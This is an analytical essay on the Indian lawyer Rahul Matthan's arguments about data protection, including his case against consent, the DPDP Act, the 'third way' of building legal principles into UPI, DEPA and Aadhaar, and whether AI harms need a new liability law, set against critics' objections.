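# Rahul Matthan on India's "third way" for AI and data governance

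## Matthan's career and the early case against consent

Rahul Matthan is an Indian technology lawyer and newspaper columnist who has advised the Indian government on data protection, digital infrastructure and AI. In 2017 he argued that asking people for consent does little to protect their personal data, and that the law should instead hold whoever uses the data responsible for any harm that results. He later argued for what he calls a "third way" of governing technology, in which the state sets broad legal principles and builds them into the shared technical rules of its digital systems. In 2025 he helped draft the government's AI guidelines.

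Matthan is a partner at the law firm Trilegal, where he heads the telecom, media and technology practice from Bengaluru. He has written a weekly column, "Ex Machina", for the business newspaper Mint since 2016, according to *What the Personal Data Protection Act Means for India* (2023), an episode of the podcast Grand Tamasha on which he was the guest. He was also a fellow of the Takshashila Institution, a Bengaluru think tank, when it published his case against consent as a discussion paper, *Beyond Consent* (2017).

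Matthan has also done government work. In *Data Breach Is A Fact Of Life In An Increasingly Digital World*, Iyer (2023) lists his work on a Reserve Bank of India committee on household finance, which reported in 2017, and on a committee on non-personal data, which the government set up in 2019. Iyer also lists his help with drafting the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 (DPDP Act). Matthan told Iyer that he had also worked on Aarogya Setu, the government's Covid-19 contact-tracing app. His Carnegie Endowment profile describes him as the Ministry of Finance's adviser on digital public infrastructure (shared digital systems for identity, payments and data exchange).

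His clients have included telecom companies and internet and data service providers. Matthan, Narendran and colleagues (2025) wrote Trilegal's guide to the DPDP Act for businesses. He therefore helped to prepare the law, comments on it in a national newspaper and advises companies on how to comply with it. These roles don't make his arguments wrong, but they are relevant when he defends a government system or predicts that businesses can cope with a rule.

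The privacy debate that Matthan joined in 2017 was largely about Aadhaar, India's national digital identity system. Aadhaar gives each resident a unique number and links it to biometric data in a central database. A bank or ration shop can ask whether a number matches a particular person, and the system returns a yes or a no. It offers no way to search the database, a design choice that Matthan regards as a privacy protection. He put enrolment at 1.37 billion people in November 2023. Iyer pressed him on people who lose subsidised food when the biometric check fails, and he answered that the system also accepts phone codes and QR codes. The economist Reetika Khera makes a different complaint in *Data and privacy* (2026), where she describes reports of welfare claimants who had to get an Aadhaar number and then sign a "consent" to data sharing or give up the benefit.

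Litigation over Aadhaar produced the Puttaswamy judgment of August 2017, in which nine judges of the Supreme Court recognised privacy as a fundamental right. Bhandari, Kak and colleagues (2018) write in *Towards a data protection framework for India* that the judges grounded the right in individual autonomy and dignity. About a week after the judgment, in Founding Fuel's online discussion *The future of privacy*, Matthan explained that the state may now intrude on privacy only under a law, to meet a real state need, and in proportion to that need. The right binds the state, but private companies would be bound only by a statute, which the Court told the government to get passed. Matthan later told Iyer that officials had become far more careful about privacy after the ruling, though he called his evidence anecdotal.

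### Why consent fails

Most data protection laws rest on notice and consent, in which a company tells people what it will collect and why, and they agree. In *Do not let mind-reading AI violate our cognitive liberty*, Matthan (2025) recalls thinking this was enough when he first worked on a data protection law. He had changed his mind by July 2017.

Matthan gives the argument most clearly in a Mercatus Center podcast interview, *Rahul Matthan on AI, Privacy, and Digital Public Infrastructure*. Consent is meaningful only if the person knows every relevant fact about what a company will collect, what it will do with the data and who else will get it. But nobody can absorb a notice containing all of that, and a shorter notice leaves the person uninformed. The problem recurs across the hundreds of services that people use. Matthan calls the result the "privacy paradox" (a phrase that researchers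 more often use for people who say they value privacy and then give it away). To show the scale of the problem, *Beyond Consent* cites a 2008 estimate by Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Faith Cranor that if Americans read the privacy policies they accept, the lost time would cost over $781 billion.

His example is Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that obtained data on millions of Facebook users. Facebook had what Matthan calls a friend-of-friends feature, which people liked because it helped them find long-lost friends. They had no idea that it also gave researchers a vast pool of people to study, and they could not have foreseen the resulting harm when they granted access.

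The case shows a problem with consent that the paradox does not. Most of the people in that pool had agreed to nothing, since a friend's click was enough to expose them. Perfectly informing users would not have solved that. According to Internet Democracy Project's *Consent, accountability and processing under the data protection law*, Matthan made a similar point about the home at a debate on India's 2018 draft law, saying that the buyer of a smart speaker has a contract with its maker, but a guest talking in the same room does not.

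*Beyond Consent* gives two further reasons, both about what happens to data after collection. Companies now connect their databases, so someone who agreed to share fitness data with one firm and shopping data with another cannot guess what the combination will reveal. Machine learning can also build an intimate profile from scraps of non-personal data, for which Indian law did not require consent. This last point is the hardest to answer, because clearer notices might reduce fatigue but cannot help where the law requires no notice. In an interview that August, Founding Fuel's *Consent isn't enough to protect data. We need accountability* (2017), Matthan added that people who refuse WhatsApp's terms lose touch with friends, so they have little real choice.

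Matthan's book *Privacy 3.0* (2018) gives the history behind this. The reviewer for The Book Review summarises its thesis as that technology both created the idea of privacy and endangers it. In the Mercatus interview, Matthan starts with Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, whose Harvard Law Review article set out a right to privacy in reaction to the portable camera. Each later technology took away people's control over something they had relied on keeping private, and lawmakers responded, sometimes hastily. Consent fits this pattern, and in a later column, *Big Data Protection* (2025), Matthan traces the rule to a 1973 American government report, written when few organisations could afford to process personal data at scale and a person could plausibly keep track of them.

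The history explains why privacy laws become outdated but not what should replace them, and a law built on accountability would presumably become outdated too. Matthan more or less accepts this. He said in the Founding Fuel discussion that nobody can imagine regulation in advance, and that lawmakers may need to act in small, regular steps.

### Accountability in place of consent

*Beyond Consent* proposes to move the burden from the person giving consent to the organisation that holds the data, whether a company or a government agency. Matthan calls this organisation the data controller. It could collect and process data without asking first, but would owe the individual a fiduciary duty, as a doctor or an accountant does to a client, and would be liable for any harm that followed. It could still ask for consent, as global companies must do elsewhere, but could not use that consent as a defence.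 If several controllers had handled the data, each would be liable for the whole loss, so the victim could pursue the richest.

Matthan lists four kinds of harm: financial loss, damage to reputation, discrimination, and manipulation of choice, which means narrowing what people are shown based on their past data. In one of his examples, a bank's algorithm learns from old records to refuse loans to people from backward castes. An applicant with good credit who is turned down could claim a breach of the right to fair treatment, whatever he had signed. Under the paper's proposals, a controller that fails to keep data secure would face a fine or imprisonment even if nobody is harmed.

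An ordinary borrower could never detect such a bias, so Matthan adds a new profession of data auditors, the "learned intermediaries". They would work in three stages:

1. Controllers publish the queries they run on their databases. A bank that asks for the caste of loan applicants gives itself away.
2. The auditor compares what goes into an algorithm with what comes out, without seeing the code.
3. If the results look harmful, the auditor can demand access to the algorithm itself.

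Audits would be compulsory for large companies and for risky businesses, and voluntary for start-ups. Above the auditors would sit a Data Commissioner, who would set standards, hear complaints and award damages of up to 5% of a company's global turnover. (Matthan gives 5% as the European penalty. The real ceiling there is 4%.)

The individual would have a right to know what data a controller holds and who has seen it, to have errors corrected, and to stop the processing, ideally one category at a time through a dashboard. If the individual was harmed, the controller would have to restore the record to its earlier state or, if that was impossible, pay compensation. The individual could not sign these rights away by contract. The state would get no general exemption for national security, and a special court modelled on the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court would have to approve any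 broad investigation.

Matthan concedes in the paper that audits come after the damage has begun, and that a bias may go undetected for years. He also says it is unclear what happens when someone tells the state to stop processing data that it uses for authentication. This question mattered in India in 2017 because the state was using Aadhaar data for that purpose.

Matthan told Founding Fuel that the change would be marginal for big international companies and that small firms would feel the cost of audits most. This prediction comes from a lawyer to the industry, and it is slightly at odds with the claim that the threat of large penalties would change behaviour.

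### The objection from control

Indian privacy advocates pushed back quickly. In Mint's *Privacy laws* (2017), Pranesh Prakash, then policy director of the Centre for Internet and Society in Bengaluru, pointed out that a person need not prove any specific harm under a consent rule but might have to under an accountability rule, which he thought would be impossible given the state of the courts. Consent also gives both sides certainty about what is allowed. The lawyer N.S. Nappinai wanted both consent and accountability, and worried about people whose data others share.

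Matthan answered that the certainty is theoretical, because nobody can now obtain truly informed consent, and that a controller is far better placed than an individual to judge whether a use will do harm. This addresses certainty but not proof. His fuller answer on proof relies on auditors, so the model depends heavily on a profession that did not exist.

Anja Kovacs, director of the Internet Democracy Project, said of the 2018 draft law that people cannot sign away any other fundamental right by contract, so ticking a box should not waive their right to privacy either. Matthan would agree with that. But Kovacs read Puttaswamy as treating meaningful consent as a pillar of autonomy, and she wanted it restored to that role. She also reported that after two days of training, people begin to ask where their data goes. If so, some of the ignorance that Matthan treats as permanent can be remedied,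 though it would be hard to give every Indian internet user two days of training.

Matthan acknowledged in the Founding Fuel discussion that he disagreed with the Court, which seemed to point towards a European-style law based on consent. He argued that a right to stop the use of data after collection protects a person's autonomy just as well, though children would need a special framework. He develops this argument in his March 2018 BloombergQuint essay, *Data Protection*, where he calls consent at the point of collection a "feeble" and largely psychological comfort when data is collected everywhere. He argues that real control would mean being able to learn who holds the data, order them to stop using it, and move it to a competitor, as a patient might when seeking a second opinion from another hospital.

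This is a serious answer, but Matthan's own paradox should apply to it too, because someone facing a dashboard of switches needs much the same knowledge as someone facing a privacy policy. He partly acknowledged this in the Mercatus interview, where he wondered whether a layperson given granular control would know how to exercise it. Control after collection therefore also depends on the auditors, who are supposed to tell people what is going on.

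Khera objects to "data rights" proposals, including Matthan's. In her view they turn privacy into something people can trade, and the poor will trade it for little. Her objection applies better to proposals for property rights in data than to *Beyond Consent*, which makes the rights inalienable. Still, Matthan says the law would not cover how anyone makes money from data, and he leaves open the question of the state's own sale of data. The welfare claimants Khera describes support his case against consent, since their consent was worthless. Their situation also shows why she would rather restrict the market than compensate people after they are harmed.

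### What Indian lawmakers did

In August 2017 the government set up a committee under B.N. Srikrishna, a former Supreme Court judge, to draft a data protection law. Matthan, Venkataraman and Patri (2018) made the accountability argument directly to the committee in *A Data Protection Framework for India*, a response to its white paper. The committee delivered a report and a draft bill in July 2018. According to PRS Legislative Research's *Report Summary on A Free and Fair Digital Economy*, the committee adopted the fiduciary idea, calling the individual the "data principal" and the company the "data fiduciary".

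In *Complexity will be the privacy law's undoing*, Matthan gave this design his "whole-hearted endorsement". At the debate on the draft, he called the clause on fair and reasonable processing his "ray of hope" and said that it could have been the entire Act. He complained that the committee had gone on to spell out purpose limits, collection limits and much else. CGAP, a body that works on financial services for the poor, was happier with the draft. In *India's Proposed Data Protection Bill Breaks from Notice and Consent*, it welcomed the shift of the burden from individuals to providers.

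The government introduced a revised bill in 2019. A Carnegie Endowment critique (2020) found that the bill misjudged the harms, raised compliance costs and weakened privacy protections against the state. A parliamentary committee reported on the bill in 2021, and in 2022 the government withdrew it and issued a much simpler draft. Parliament passed the DPDP Act in August 2023.

Informed consent, under sections 4 to 6, is still the Act's foundation according to *Looking Beyond Individual Privacy* (Sukriti and Srivastava, 2026), although section 7 lists "legitimate uses" that do not require it. Traces of *Beyond Consent* remain in the word "fiduciary" and in the requirement that the most significant data handlers appoint an independent auditor, although that auditor checks for compliance with the Act, not for harm. The Act's remedies are much further from Matthan's. The top penalty is 250 crore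 rupees (2.5 billion, or about $30 million) per instance, according to KPMG's *Decoding the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2023), whereas Matthan had wanted penalties based on a share of global turnover. The money goes to the state, and the Act gives the injured person no compensation.

Within days, Matthan called the Act imperfect in *We've got work to do* and told fellow specialists to stop the hand-wringing. He was glad that lawmakers had all but dropped data localisation, the requirement to keep data inside India, but he regretted the loss of the "data trust score" from the 2018 draft and feared that requiring parental consent up to the age of 18 would do harm. The critics had larger worries. Anjali Bhardwaj and Amrita Johri, whose article the Supreme Court Observer summarises, objected that the government could exempt private companies from the law by simple notification.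 In an interview with Nakade (2023), the digital rights lawyer Apar Gupta called the Act an outlier, and "not in a good way". Matthan found this sort of response "petulant" and said that legislators must satisfy people who disagree.

In 2017 he had insisted that the law bind the state as firmly as it binds companies, and that consent should protect no one from liability. He mentioned neither point among his regrets in August 2023. As an adviser who had helped prepare the law, he may have been unwilling to criticize its foundation in the week it passed, or he may have thought the argument was lost.

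The consent provisions are not yet in force. PSA Legal (2026) reports that they take effect on 13 May 2027, and that the provision on registering consent managers, the intermediaries through which people will give and withdraw consent, takes effect earlier, on 13 November 2026.

### Tort law and data minimisation

Matthan returned to consent in October 2024 with *Homo Privaticus*. The title refers to an ideal internet user who reads every notice, understands it and chooses freely, a cousin of the perfectly rational *homo economicus*. Data protection law borrows this figure from contract law, where liability depends on what the parties agreed. Real users face take-it-or-leave-it terms and "dark patterns", interface designs that trick them into giving up more than they meant to. Matthan now names tort law as the alternative, under which people who injure others must pay for it whether or not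 they had an agreement. He takes the contrast between contract and tort from Ignacio Cofone's *The Privacy Fallacy* and says it matches what he proposed in 2017.

The new version is more modest. Matthan accepts that India has committed itself to consent, and hopes that the Data Protection Board, the new regulator, will read tort principles into the Act alongside the statutory penalties. That will be difficult for a board that can fine companies but cannot award damages. The column also leaves out the auditors. Without them, Prakash's objection about proof applies in full again, because a tort claimant normally has to show both the harm and who caused it.

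*Big Data Protection*, from May 2025, criticises the other principles from the 1973 report. Purpose limits require a company to say in advance how it will use data, but nobody could have predicted most present uses of AI when the data was collected. Retention limits make hospitals delete records that a medical AI system would need to detect trends over decades. Data minimisation, the rule that an organisation should collect no more data than its purpose requires, deprives AI systems of training data. Matthan would rather let data accumulate and protect people by technical means, such as anonymisation, confidential computing (processing data inside sealed hardware) and federated learning (training a model on data where it is stored instead of gathering it in one place).

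Vidushi Marda, then a policy adviser at the free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19, had argued nearly the reverse in the 2018 debates. Marda faulted the draft law for lacking a principle of data minimisation, and asked for a higher bar on collection because an address alone can reveal income or caste. Khera adds that anonymisation is easy to undo. Matthan's own 2017 paper supports their argument. Its third reason for giving up on consent was that machine learning can infer sensitive facts from innocuous data, but in 2025 he gave that same ability, applied to fitness trackers and loan applications, as his reason for keeping more data.

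## The third way: writing legal principles into digital infrastructure

Matthan's preference for technical protection comes from his work on India's digital public infrastructure, the subject of his book *The Third Way* (2023). In it, he argues that a government can build legal principles into this infrastructure so that any software running on it has to follow them.

Technology governance is commonly divided into three models, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford describes in *Digital Empires*: an American one that trusts the market, a Chinese one that serves the state, and a European one that starts from rights. The title of Matthan's book, *The Third Way*, responds to this division. In a Mint column with the same title, he sorts the same countries by who sets the rules that users live under. In the US, companies set them through the design of their platforms. He thinks this is also true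 in China, except that the state strictly supervises the companies. He therefore counts the US and China as one way, and Europe, where laws specify in detail what companies may do, as the second.

He finds fault with both. He argues that companies left to govern will serve their shareholders in the US and national security in China, while European law reflects better values but arrives late. In *The Third Way*, a podcast interview with Law and Other Things, he gave the example of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It took perhaps a decade to negotiate and came into effect only in 2018, when other new technologies already needed rules.

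Under the third way, the law would state only broad principles, which go out of date slowly. A regulator would write them into a protocol, the common technical rules that a system must follow to exchange data or payments with others, and would revise the protocol as technology changed. Companies could build whatever they liked as long as it worked with the protocol. Matthan would keep the other two ways as well. Companies would write some of the rules, and legislators would have to decide which principles belong in the code.

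Matthan acknowledges that the idea is not his own. Lawrence Lessig, an American legal scholar, argued in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999) that software constrains people online much as law does. Matthan complains that regulators could have put democratic values into that code two decades ago but left the job to companies. He adds India to Lessig's argument as a working example.

The categories are rough. Shruti Rajagopalan, the economist who interviewed Matthan for the Mercatus Center, thought China deserved its own category, which would make India's the fourth way. Matthan conceded that he might be "overfitting just because I like three". He also said that GDPR is largely a law of principles, and that later guidance made it prescriptive, which could happen to an Indian law too. India also reversed the theory's order by building the infrastructure more than a decade before it passed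 a data protection law, so for most of that time engineers and officials chose the principles, not Parliament.

### How UPI enforces its rules

The Unified Payments Interface (UPI) is the simpler of Matthan's two main examples. He and Shreya Ramann describe its three layers in a chapter of *Data Governance, Asian Alternatives* (Feigenbaum, Nelson and colleagues, 2022). The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), a non-profit company, runs the bottom layer, a switch that routes payment messages. Banks form the middle layer and hold the money. Payment apps such as Google Pay and PhonePe form the top layer and face much lighter regulation.

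Suppose a customer buys vegetables at a street stall. Her app sends a message through the switch, her bank debits her account, and the seller's bank credits the same amount at the same moment. She needs only the seller's payment address, a short string that reveals nothing about the seller's bank account. Her app doesn't have to come from her bank, and the seller can use a different app. Matthan said he had not realised how unusual this was until he visited Brazil, where most people used the national system, Pix, through their own bank's app.

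An app that does not follow the protocol cannot exchange messages with anyone else on the system. This is the main difference from ordinary regulation, under which a company can break a rule and apologise later. In Matthan's words, "the protocol doesn't allow shades of gray". But the rules cover only the payment message, and companies can build around it without permission. Paytm, for example, made a small speaker called the sound box that announces each payment in the shopkeeper's language, so a busy or illiterate seller knows the money has arrived.

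Some standards start as companies' own inventions. Payment apps each introduced their own QR codes, so shops had to display several until a common standard, Bharat QR, let any app read a single code. Matthan sees this as the right division of labour, in which companies experiment and the regulator later turns the best results into a standard.

UPI handled 24.72 billion transactions in November 2026, or about 824 million a day, worth a total of 31.13 trillion rupees, according to IANS's *Festive cheer* (2026). The monthly count is roughly double the 12 billion that Matthan gave in the Mercatus interview. The payments are mostly small. UPI accounted for 86.7% of India's payment transactions but only 9.6% of their value in the first half of 2026, according to central bank data reported in IANS's *UPI accounts for 86.7 pc of India's payment transaction volumes* (2026).

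These numbers show that a public protocol can work at enormous scale and that companies will build on it. They are weaker evidence that legal principles in general can be written into infrastructure. UPI is best at enforcing interoperability, which is easy to express in code because a message either gets through or does not.

### A loan application through DEPA

The Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA) is a harder test of this approach because it tries to put privacy law into code. It was first used in finance, where India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), licenses companies called account aggregators to act as consent managers.

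Take a woman who wants a loan from a lender that is not her bank. Without DEPA she would typically upload her bank statements as PDFs, which a borrower can doctor, or share her online banking password, which is risky. With DEPA she first signs up with an aggregator and links her accounts to it. The rest takes five steps:

1. The lender sends the aggregator a request in a standard electronic form, which states what records it wants, why, and how long it will keep them.
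2. The aggregator forwards the request to her.
3. She approves or refuses it.
4. If she approves, the aggregator sends her bank a digitally signed request.
5. The bank checks the approval, encrypts the records and sends them through the aggregator to the lender.

The aggregator knows which institutions she uses and who is asking for her data, but it cannot read or store the records that pass through it. The lender sees the records she approved and never learns her password. Matthan and Ramann call the arrangement "double-blind", but the electronic form names the institution asking for the records, so her bank, which already has them, presumably learns that she is seeking credit elsewhere.

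They also list the privacy principles that the design supports. The form gives notice and records consent. The lender makes the request when it needs the data, so the request can be narrow, and encryption keeps the data confidential. The borrower can withdraw her consent, and the system can keep a log of every consent she has given.

Two years later, in *Tech Solutions for Use Limitation* (2024), Matthan was more careful. He wrote that the system has put most data protection principles into code, but not use limitation, the rule that a company may use data only for the purpose it stated. Once the lender has decrypted the records, only its promise and the law restrain it from using them for something else. He pointed to a proposal that would split the data into pieces and process them without revealing the whole to anyone. Retention looks like a second gap, although he does not list it, since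 a lender with a readable copy can presumably keep it. DEPA therefore enforces privacy rules in code until the data arrives, and after that it depends on the kind of regulation that Matthan considers slow.

The network has grown quickly. It had completed about a million consent requests by August 2022. By October 2026 it had 17 aggregators and more than 1,000 institutions requesting data, and was carrying more than 295 million data shares a month, according to Business Standard's *Interoperability within AA network may reduce drop-offs at lender's end* (2026). Sahamati, the industry's self-regulatory body, estimates that aggregators supported 36.8 million loans in the financial year to March 2026. IANS's *India's Account Aggregator ecosystem drives Rs 3.82 lakh crore loans in FY26* (2026) reports that these loans made up 8.4% of retail and small-business lending by value.

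IT for Change's *Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture* (2021) explains that one purpose of the scheme was to get credit to people whom lenders overlook. Sahamati reports that first-time borrowers took 18.2% of the loans at participating institutions. Without the same figure for other loans, it is hard to tell whether the system has widened access or only made existing lending faster.

DEPA has done worse than UPI on interoperability. Matthan told Rajagopalan that the aggregator network was completely decentralised, with no central switch. But an open protocol was not enough to connect companies, because each bank and lender still had to sign a separate contract with each aggregator, and most stopped at four or five. A borrower who had enrolled with the wrong aggregator often dropped out of the application. The RBI ordered aggregators to work with one another, and Business Standard's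 *Cutoff for interoperability in account aggregator network now December 1* (2026) gives 1 December 2026 as the date for the change. The regulator fixed the problem, as Matthan's theory predicts, but only after about five years.

Matthan and Ramann extend the argument to other kinds of data. In health, a patient could use DEPA to send hospital records to an insurer, with a separate consent manager in between. Their account of non-personal data fits the theory less well. In 2020, a government committee that included Matthan proposed that businesses list the non-personal data they hold. Trustees acting for a community would be able to demand some of it for public purposes, subject to a new authority's approval. Matthan and Ramann call this "technolegal", but it consists mostly of duties and approvals, so it looks more like the European model. A public system also does not automatically protect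 privacy well. Kapoor (2023), in *Operationalizing Privacy by Design*, scored the aggregator framework and the Aarogya Setu contact-tracing app, another of Matthan's projects, against the same privacy method. The paper found that the framework embodied the method "exceptionally" and the app "only averagely". Kapoor, then a law student, thanks Matthan for his comments and his seminar, so the review was not hostile.

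### Who controls the protocol

Rajagopalan's main objection is to NPCI. She said the banks that already dominate Indian finance control it, and that most of the banks on its board are state-owned and have little to fear from losing money. They have reason to keep out foreign networks and new technologies such as blockchain. NPCI has no competitor, and as a non-profit it has no owners pressing it to innovate. A large private platform might at least face a challenger one day, but NPCI has the government's backing.

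Matthan replied that the board also includes Google Pay, PhonePe, Paytm and private banks, along with outspoken independent members. He had attended two or three of its meetings as an outside expert and found them rigorous, though he admitted this was anecdotal. He also argued that competition happens where customers can see it, since a user can switch to PhonePe at once if Google Pay fails. Yet in the same answer he said these two apps handled close to 80% of payments, which is a high concentration for an open system.

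His better argument is that if a second NPCI could not exchange payments with the first, shops would have to choose between them, and users would lose the convenience that makes UPI valuable. If the two could exchange payments, another organization would have to coordinate them, and it would have the same power that NPCI has now. This is a good reason to accept one operator, but it makes who runs that operator more important.

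Rajagopalan also objected to the word "public". Economists use "public good" for something that nobody can be kept from using, but only institutions licensed by the RBI can hold accounts and move money on UPI. She thought the system could have weakened the power of the RBI and the incumbent banks but had "fossilized" it instead. Speaking partly as a lawyer, Matthan replied that the term is digital public *infrastructure*, which has no such definition. He also said that licensing is a problem of banking policy and that the RBI would never let software undermine its rules. He would have liked a more open system and has pushed NPCI to open-source its code, so far without success.

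This answer is realistic, but it narrows the claim. A protocol can open up competition only among the companies that the regulator admits. Matthan's description of UPI as infrastructure for the "long tail" of home cooks and street sellers is accurate within that limit, because they are customers of the payment system and were not trying to become banks.

Asked whether government control concerned him, Matthan said that in a sense it did, because someone has to keep upgrading the protocol and governments are not good at this. Changes to the core of UPI need the RBI's approval, and he feared that the RBI's technology arm was not moving fast enough. He told Law and Other Things that there was a significant risk of protocols ossifying. Speed is supposed to be the third way's advantage over European law, so revising protocols slowly would lose much of the benefit.

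His remedy is to set up independent, non-profit standards bodies, like those that maintain the internet's technical rules, and to protect them from capture by companies or government departments. He leaves their governance for others to work out. But internet standards bodies mostly settle technical questions, whereas Matthan's protocols would also carry legal principles. Deciding how much data a lender may request is partly a political choice, and a legislature would have a stronger claim to make it than an independent body of engineers. Greater independence would also make the body harder for voters to correct.

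### Aadhaar and the power of the state

Digital rights critics have focused on Aadhaar, the identity system that much of this infrastructure relies on. The case for it starts with the problems before Aadhaar, when, Matthan and Ramann write, an estimated 400 million Indians had no identification and 10% to 60% of welfare money went astray, depending on the programme. They say removing duplicate beneficiaries had saved the government almost $30 billion by March 2021.

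Critics reply that the system also shuts out people who are entitled to help. Matthan admires the yes-or-no quality of a protocol, but it becomes a problem when a fingerprint check fails at a ration shop, because a shopkeeper who has known the customer for years may not be able to overrule the machine. Matthan answers that the system also accepts phone codes and QR codes, but these help only people who have a working phone or the right piece of paper. The savings figure doesn't resolve the criticism either, because the government saves money whether officials remove a fraudulent claimant or wrongly strike an eligible person off a list.

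A related complaint is that people are forced to use Aadhaar. Rajagopalan said that banks and local offices now demand it almost everywhere, whatever the courts have said about making it mandatory. Matthan replied that he nearly always refuses to hand over his card and gets away with it. One hotel asked him for a different document because the rules on storing Aadhaar numbers had become a burden. He conceded that his "slightly scary reputation" as a privacy lawyer might help, and that Aadhaar remains compulsory for taxpayers and for people claiming welfare benefits. It is therefore required of the people least able to refuse, as Khera's account of welfare claimants suggests.

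Rajagopalan also argued that Indians have more choice and control in dealing with private companies than with the state. Matthan pointed out that the law was stricter with the state when they spoke, because the Puttaswamy judgment bound the state, while the privacy statute for companies had not yet taken effect. He also points to the design of the newer systems, most of which leave data where an institution first collected it and move it only on request. This limits the damage from any one breach. The exception is Aadhaar, which he describes as highly centralised.

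These safeguards are useful against leaks and careless officials. They offer less protection against a government that wants to misuse the system, because the same government can influence the protocol. Matthan would not give the state complete control because it is "terrible at innovation", which is a concern about quality rather than abuse. He also overlooks state abuse when he sorts countries by whether companies or regulators set the rules. This groups the US with China and leaves out what the state can force a platform to do, the difference that most concerns civil liberties groups.

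### Consent by another route

DEPA relies on consent, which Matthan had declared broken in 2017, but it fixes part of what he criticised. When a borrower wants a loan, she gets a short request for particular records instead of a long privacy policy that covers every future use of her data, and she can see what she will get in return. Matthan and Ramann say that this makes consent more meaningful.

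Other parts of his criticism still apply. If the borrower refuses, she may lose the loan, much as people who refused WhatsApp's terms lost touch with their friends. She cannot know what an algorithm will infer from a year of transactions. Her statements also show payments to and from relatives, landlords and doctors who did not agree to share them, similar to Facebook's friend-of-friends problem.

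Users also don't necessarily approve each transfer separately, although Matthan and Ramann describe the system that way. By June 2026 the network had recorded more than 5 billion data fetches on about 450 million consents, or about eleven fetches per consent, according to IANS's *India's Account Aggregator ecosystem facilitates nearly 3.8 crore financial services in FY26* (2026). Some consents probably cover several accounts, and apps that track a person's finances probably collect data repeatedly on one consent. A user who approved such an app a year ago may have forgotten about it.

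Matthan's best defence is that DEPA's real purpose is to let people move their data from one institution to another, not to manage consent. In *Consent Managers* (2025), he objects to calling it a consent management framework for this reason. He welcomes the draft rules under the DPDP Act for the same reason, since they would extend this kind of transfer beyond finance and require that consent managers be unable to read the data they carry. On this view, the borrower's approval is an instruction to her bank, and it should not excuse anything the lender does afterwards.

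DEPA supplies only part of what Matthan wanted, because no protocol can impose the liability for harm that he proposed in 2017. Software can check whether a request has a valid signature, but not whether a lender treated an applicant fairly. The bank with the caste-biased algorithm in *Beyond Consent* could comply fully with DEPA and would get better data from it.

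## Does AI need its own law? Matthan's answers from 2018 to 2025

Liability for harm therefore has to come from the law, and lawyers disagree about whether existing law is enough when AI causes the harm. Matthan has argued both that it is and that it is not, starting each time from the same lecture.

### One lecture, two conclusions

Frank Easterbrook, an American federal judge, gave the lecture, "Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse", in 1996. He said that courts had decided many cases about horse sales and people kicked by horses, but nobody needed a course on horse law to understand them. The general law of property, torts and commercial transactions was enough. He thought lawyers should treat the internet the same way.

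In 2018 Matthan doubted that this advice would work for AI. An Indian government task force had recommended that the legal provisions for users of AI should apply equally to autonomous machines. Matthan's *Artificial Intelligence and the Law of the Horse* tests this idea on a driverless car. Whoever controls a vehicle is legally liable for the harm it causes, but the passenger in a driverless car controls nothing, so on a strict reading the car is liable. Since a car is not a legal person, the victim has no one to sue. Holding the programmer liable does not work either, because nobody can trace a neural network's decision to a particular line of code. Matthan concluded that AI would need a new and perhaps "bespoke" framework.

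The victim could sue the manufacturer, so the claim that there is no one to sue is too strong. India's Consumer Protection Act, passed the following year, expressly allows claims against makers of defective products. But the victim would still have to show that the car was defective, which is difficult when nobody can explain the model. The model's opacity is therefore a better reason for a new framework than the supposed lack of a defendant.

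Matthan also wanted different rules for different uses. People don't much care how a model detects an early cancer or forecasts rain, as long as it is right. But he argued that a program that helps to sentence criminals should have to be explainable, even if that makes it less accurate. Existing law already requires judges to give reasons for a sentence, but it doesn't specify how a software company must build the program.

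By 11 December 2024 he had come to agree with Easterbrook. In *A New AI Law*, a Mint column, he advised people writing about AI regulation to heed the judge, and went through the harms that worried them. A faked voice or video of a real person is impersonation, which violates the Information Technology Act of 2000 and is a crime under the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, India's criminal code of 2023. If it damages the person's reputation, it is also defamation. Turning one community against another is an offence under section 196 of the code, with or without AI. He thought existing law also covered misleading advertising, election interference, forgery and bias. In his view, India needed to train its regulators in how criminals use AI, in new forensic methods, and in using AI for detection.

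In the examples Matthan works through, a person uses AI to do something already illegal, and the police can charge that person, but nobody in the driverless car has done anything wrong. He mentions his earlier column on Easterbrook without saying that it reached the opposite conclusion, and he doesn't return to the car. Section 196 has the same gap, because Indian courts have required intent for this kind of offence, and a chatbot that gives an inflammatory answer to an innocent question has no intent.

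Bias fits his list worst, because India has no general statute against discrimination by private companies. Matthan himself had written in *Beyond Consent* that biased lending called for new rules and institutions.

His conclusion was nevertheless common in India at the time. *India's Advance on AI Regulation* (Mohanty and Sahu, 2024) drew on 17 interviews with officials, executives, lawyers and scholars, along with other discussions. It found broad agreement that the country did not need a comprehensive AI law yet, and none of the industry representatives wanted one. There was less agreement on Matthan's reason. Some lawyers would apply existing law, while others wanted a separate law for unintended harms. Academics thought existing laws were poorly equipped for the new risks, and several experts conceded that the liability rules needed a significant update.

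Easterbrook is also an odd ally for Matthan, whose book *The Third Way* borrows Lessig's idea of code as law. Lessig wrote the best-known reply to Easterbrook in 1999, arguing that the internet did teach lawyers something general because it showed them how software regulates behaviour. Matthan can accept both men's views if he means only that AI needs no separate statute, but he can't also hold that digital technology raises no distinctive legal problems, since the third way is his answer to one.

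### When nobody has misused the system

In *AI Liability*, published two weeks before *A New AI Law*, Matthan addressed harm that no user intends. He explains that a language model builds its answers by predicting the most likely next word, and that no amount of work will eliminate its errors. He would not try to eliminate them, because he thinks the unexpected connections that produce them also make the models useful. The law, however, is "binary." It defines what is allowed and punishes anyone who goes beyond it. Developers cannot promise that a system will stay within those limits if they can't predict what it will say.

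He therefore proposes a "radically different approach to liability", in which developers would not be liable for one-off harms. If a system kept producing harmful output, those responsible would get notice and a chance to fix it, and would be liable only if they failed to. He suggests a stricter rule for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, where AI can explain dangerous knowledge to people with no training.

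This treats the law as more rigid than it is. Negligence law already requires reasonable care, not a perfect outcome, and drug companies may sell medicines they know will harm a small share of patients. The pass also leaves the first victim with nothing, and "one-off" is hard to define for a system with a huge number of users. A chatbot that answers a billion questions a day and defames someone in one answer per million would defame people a thousand times a day.

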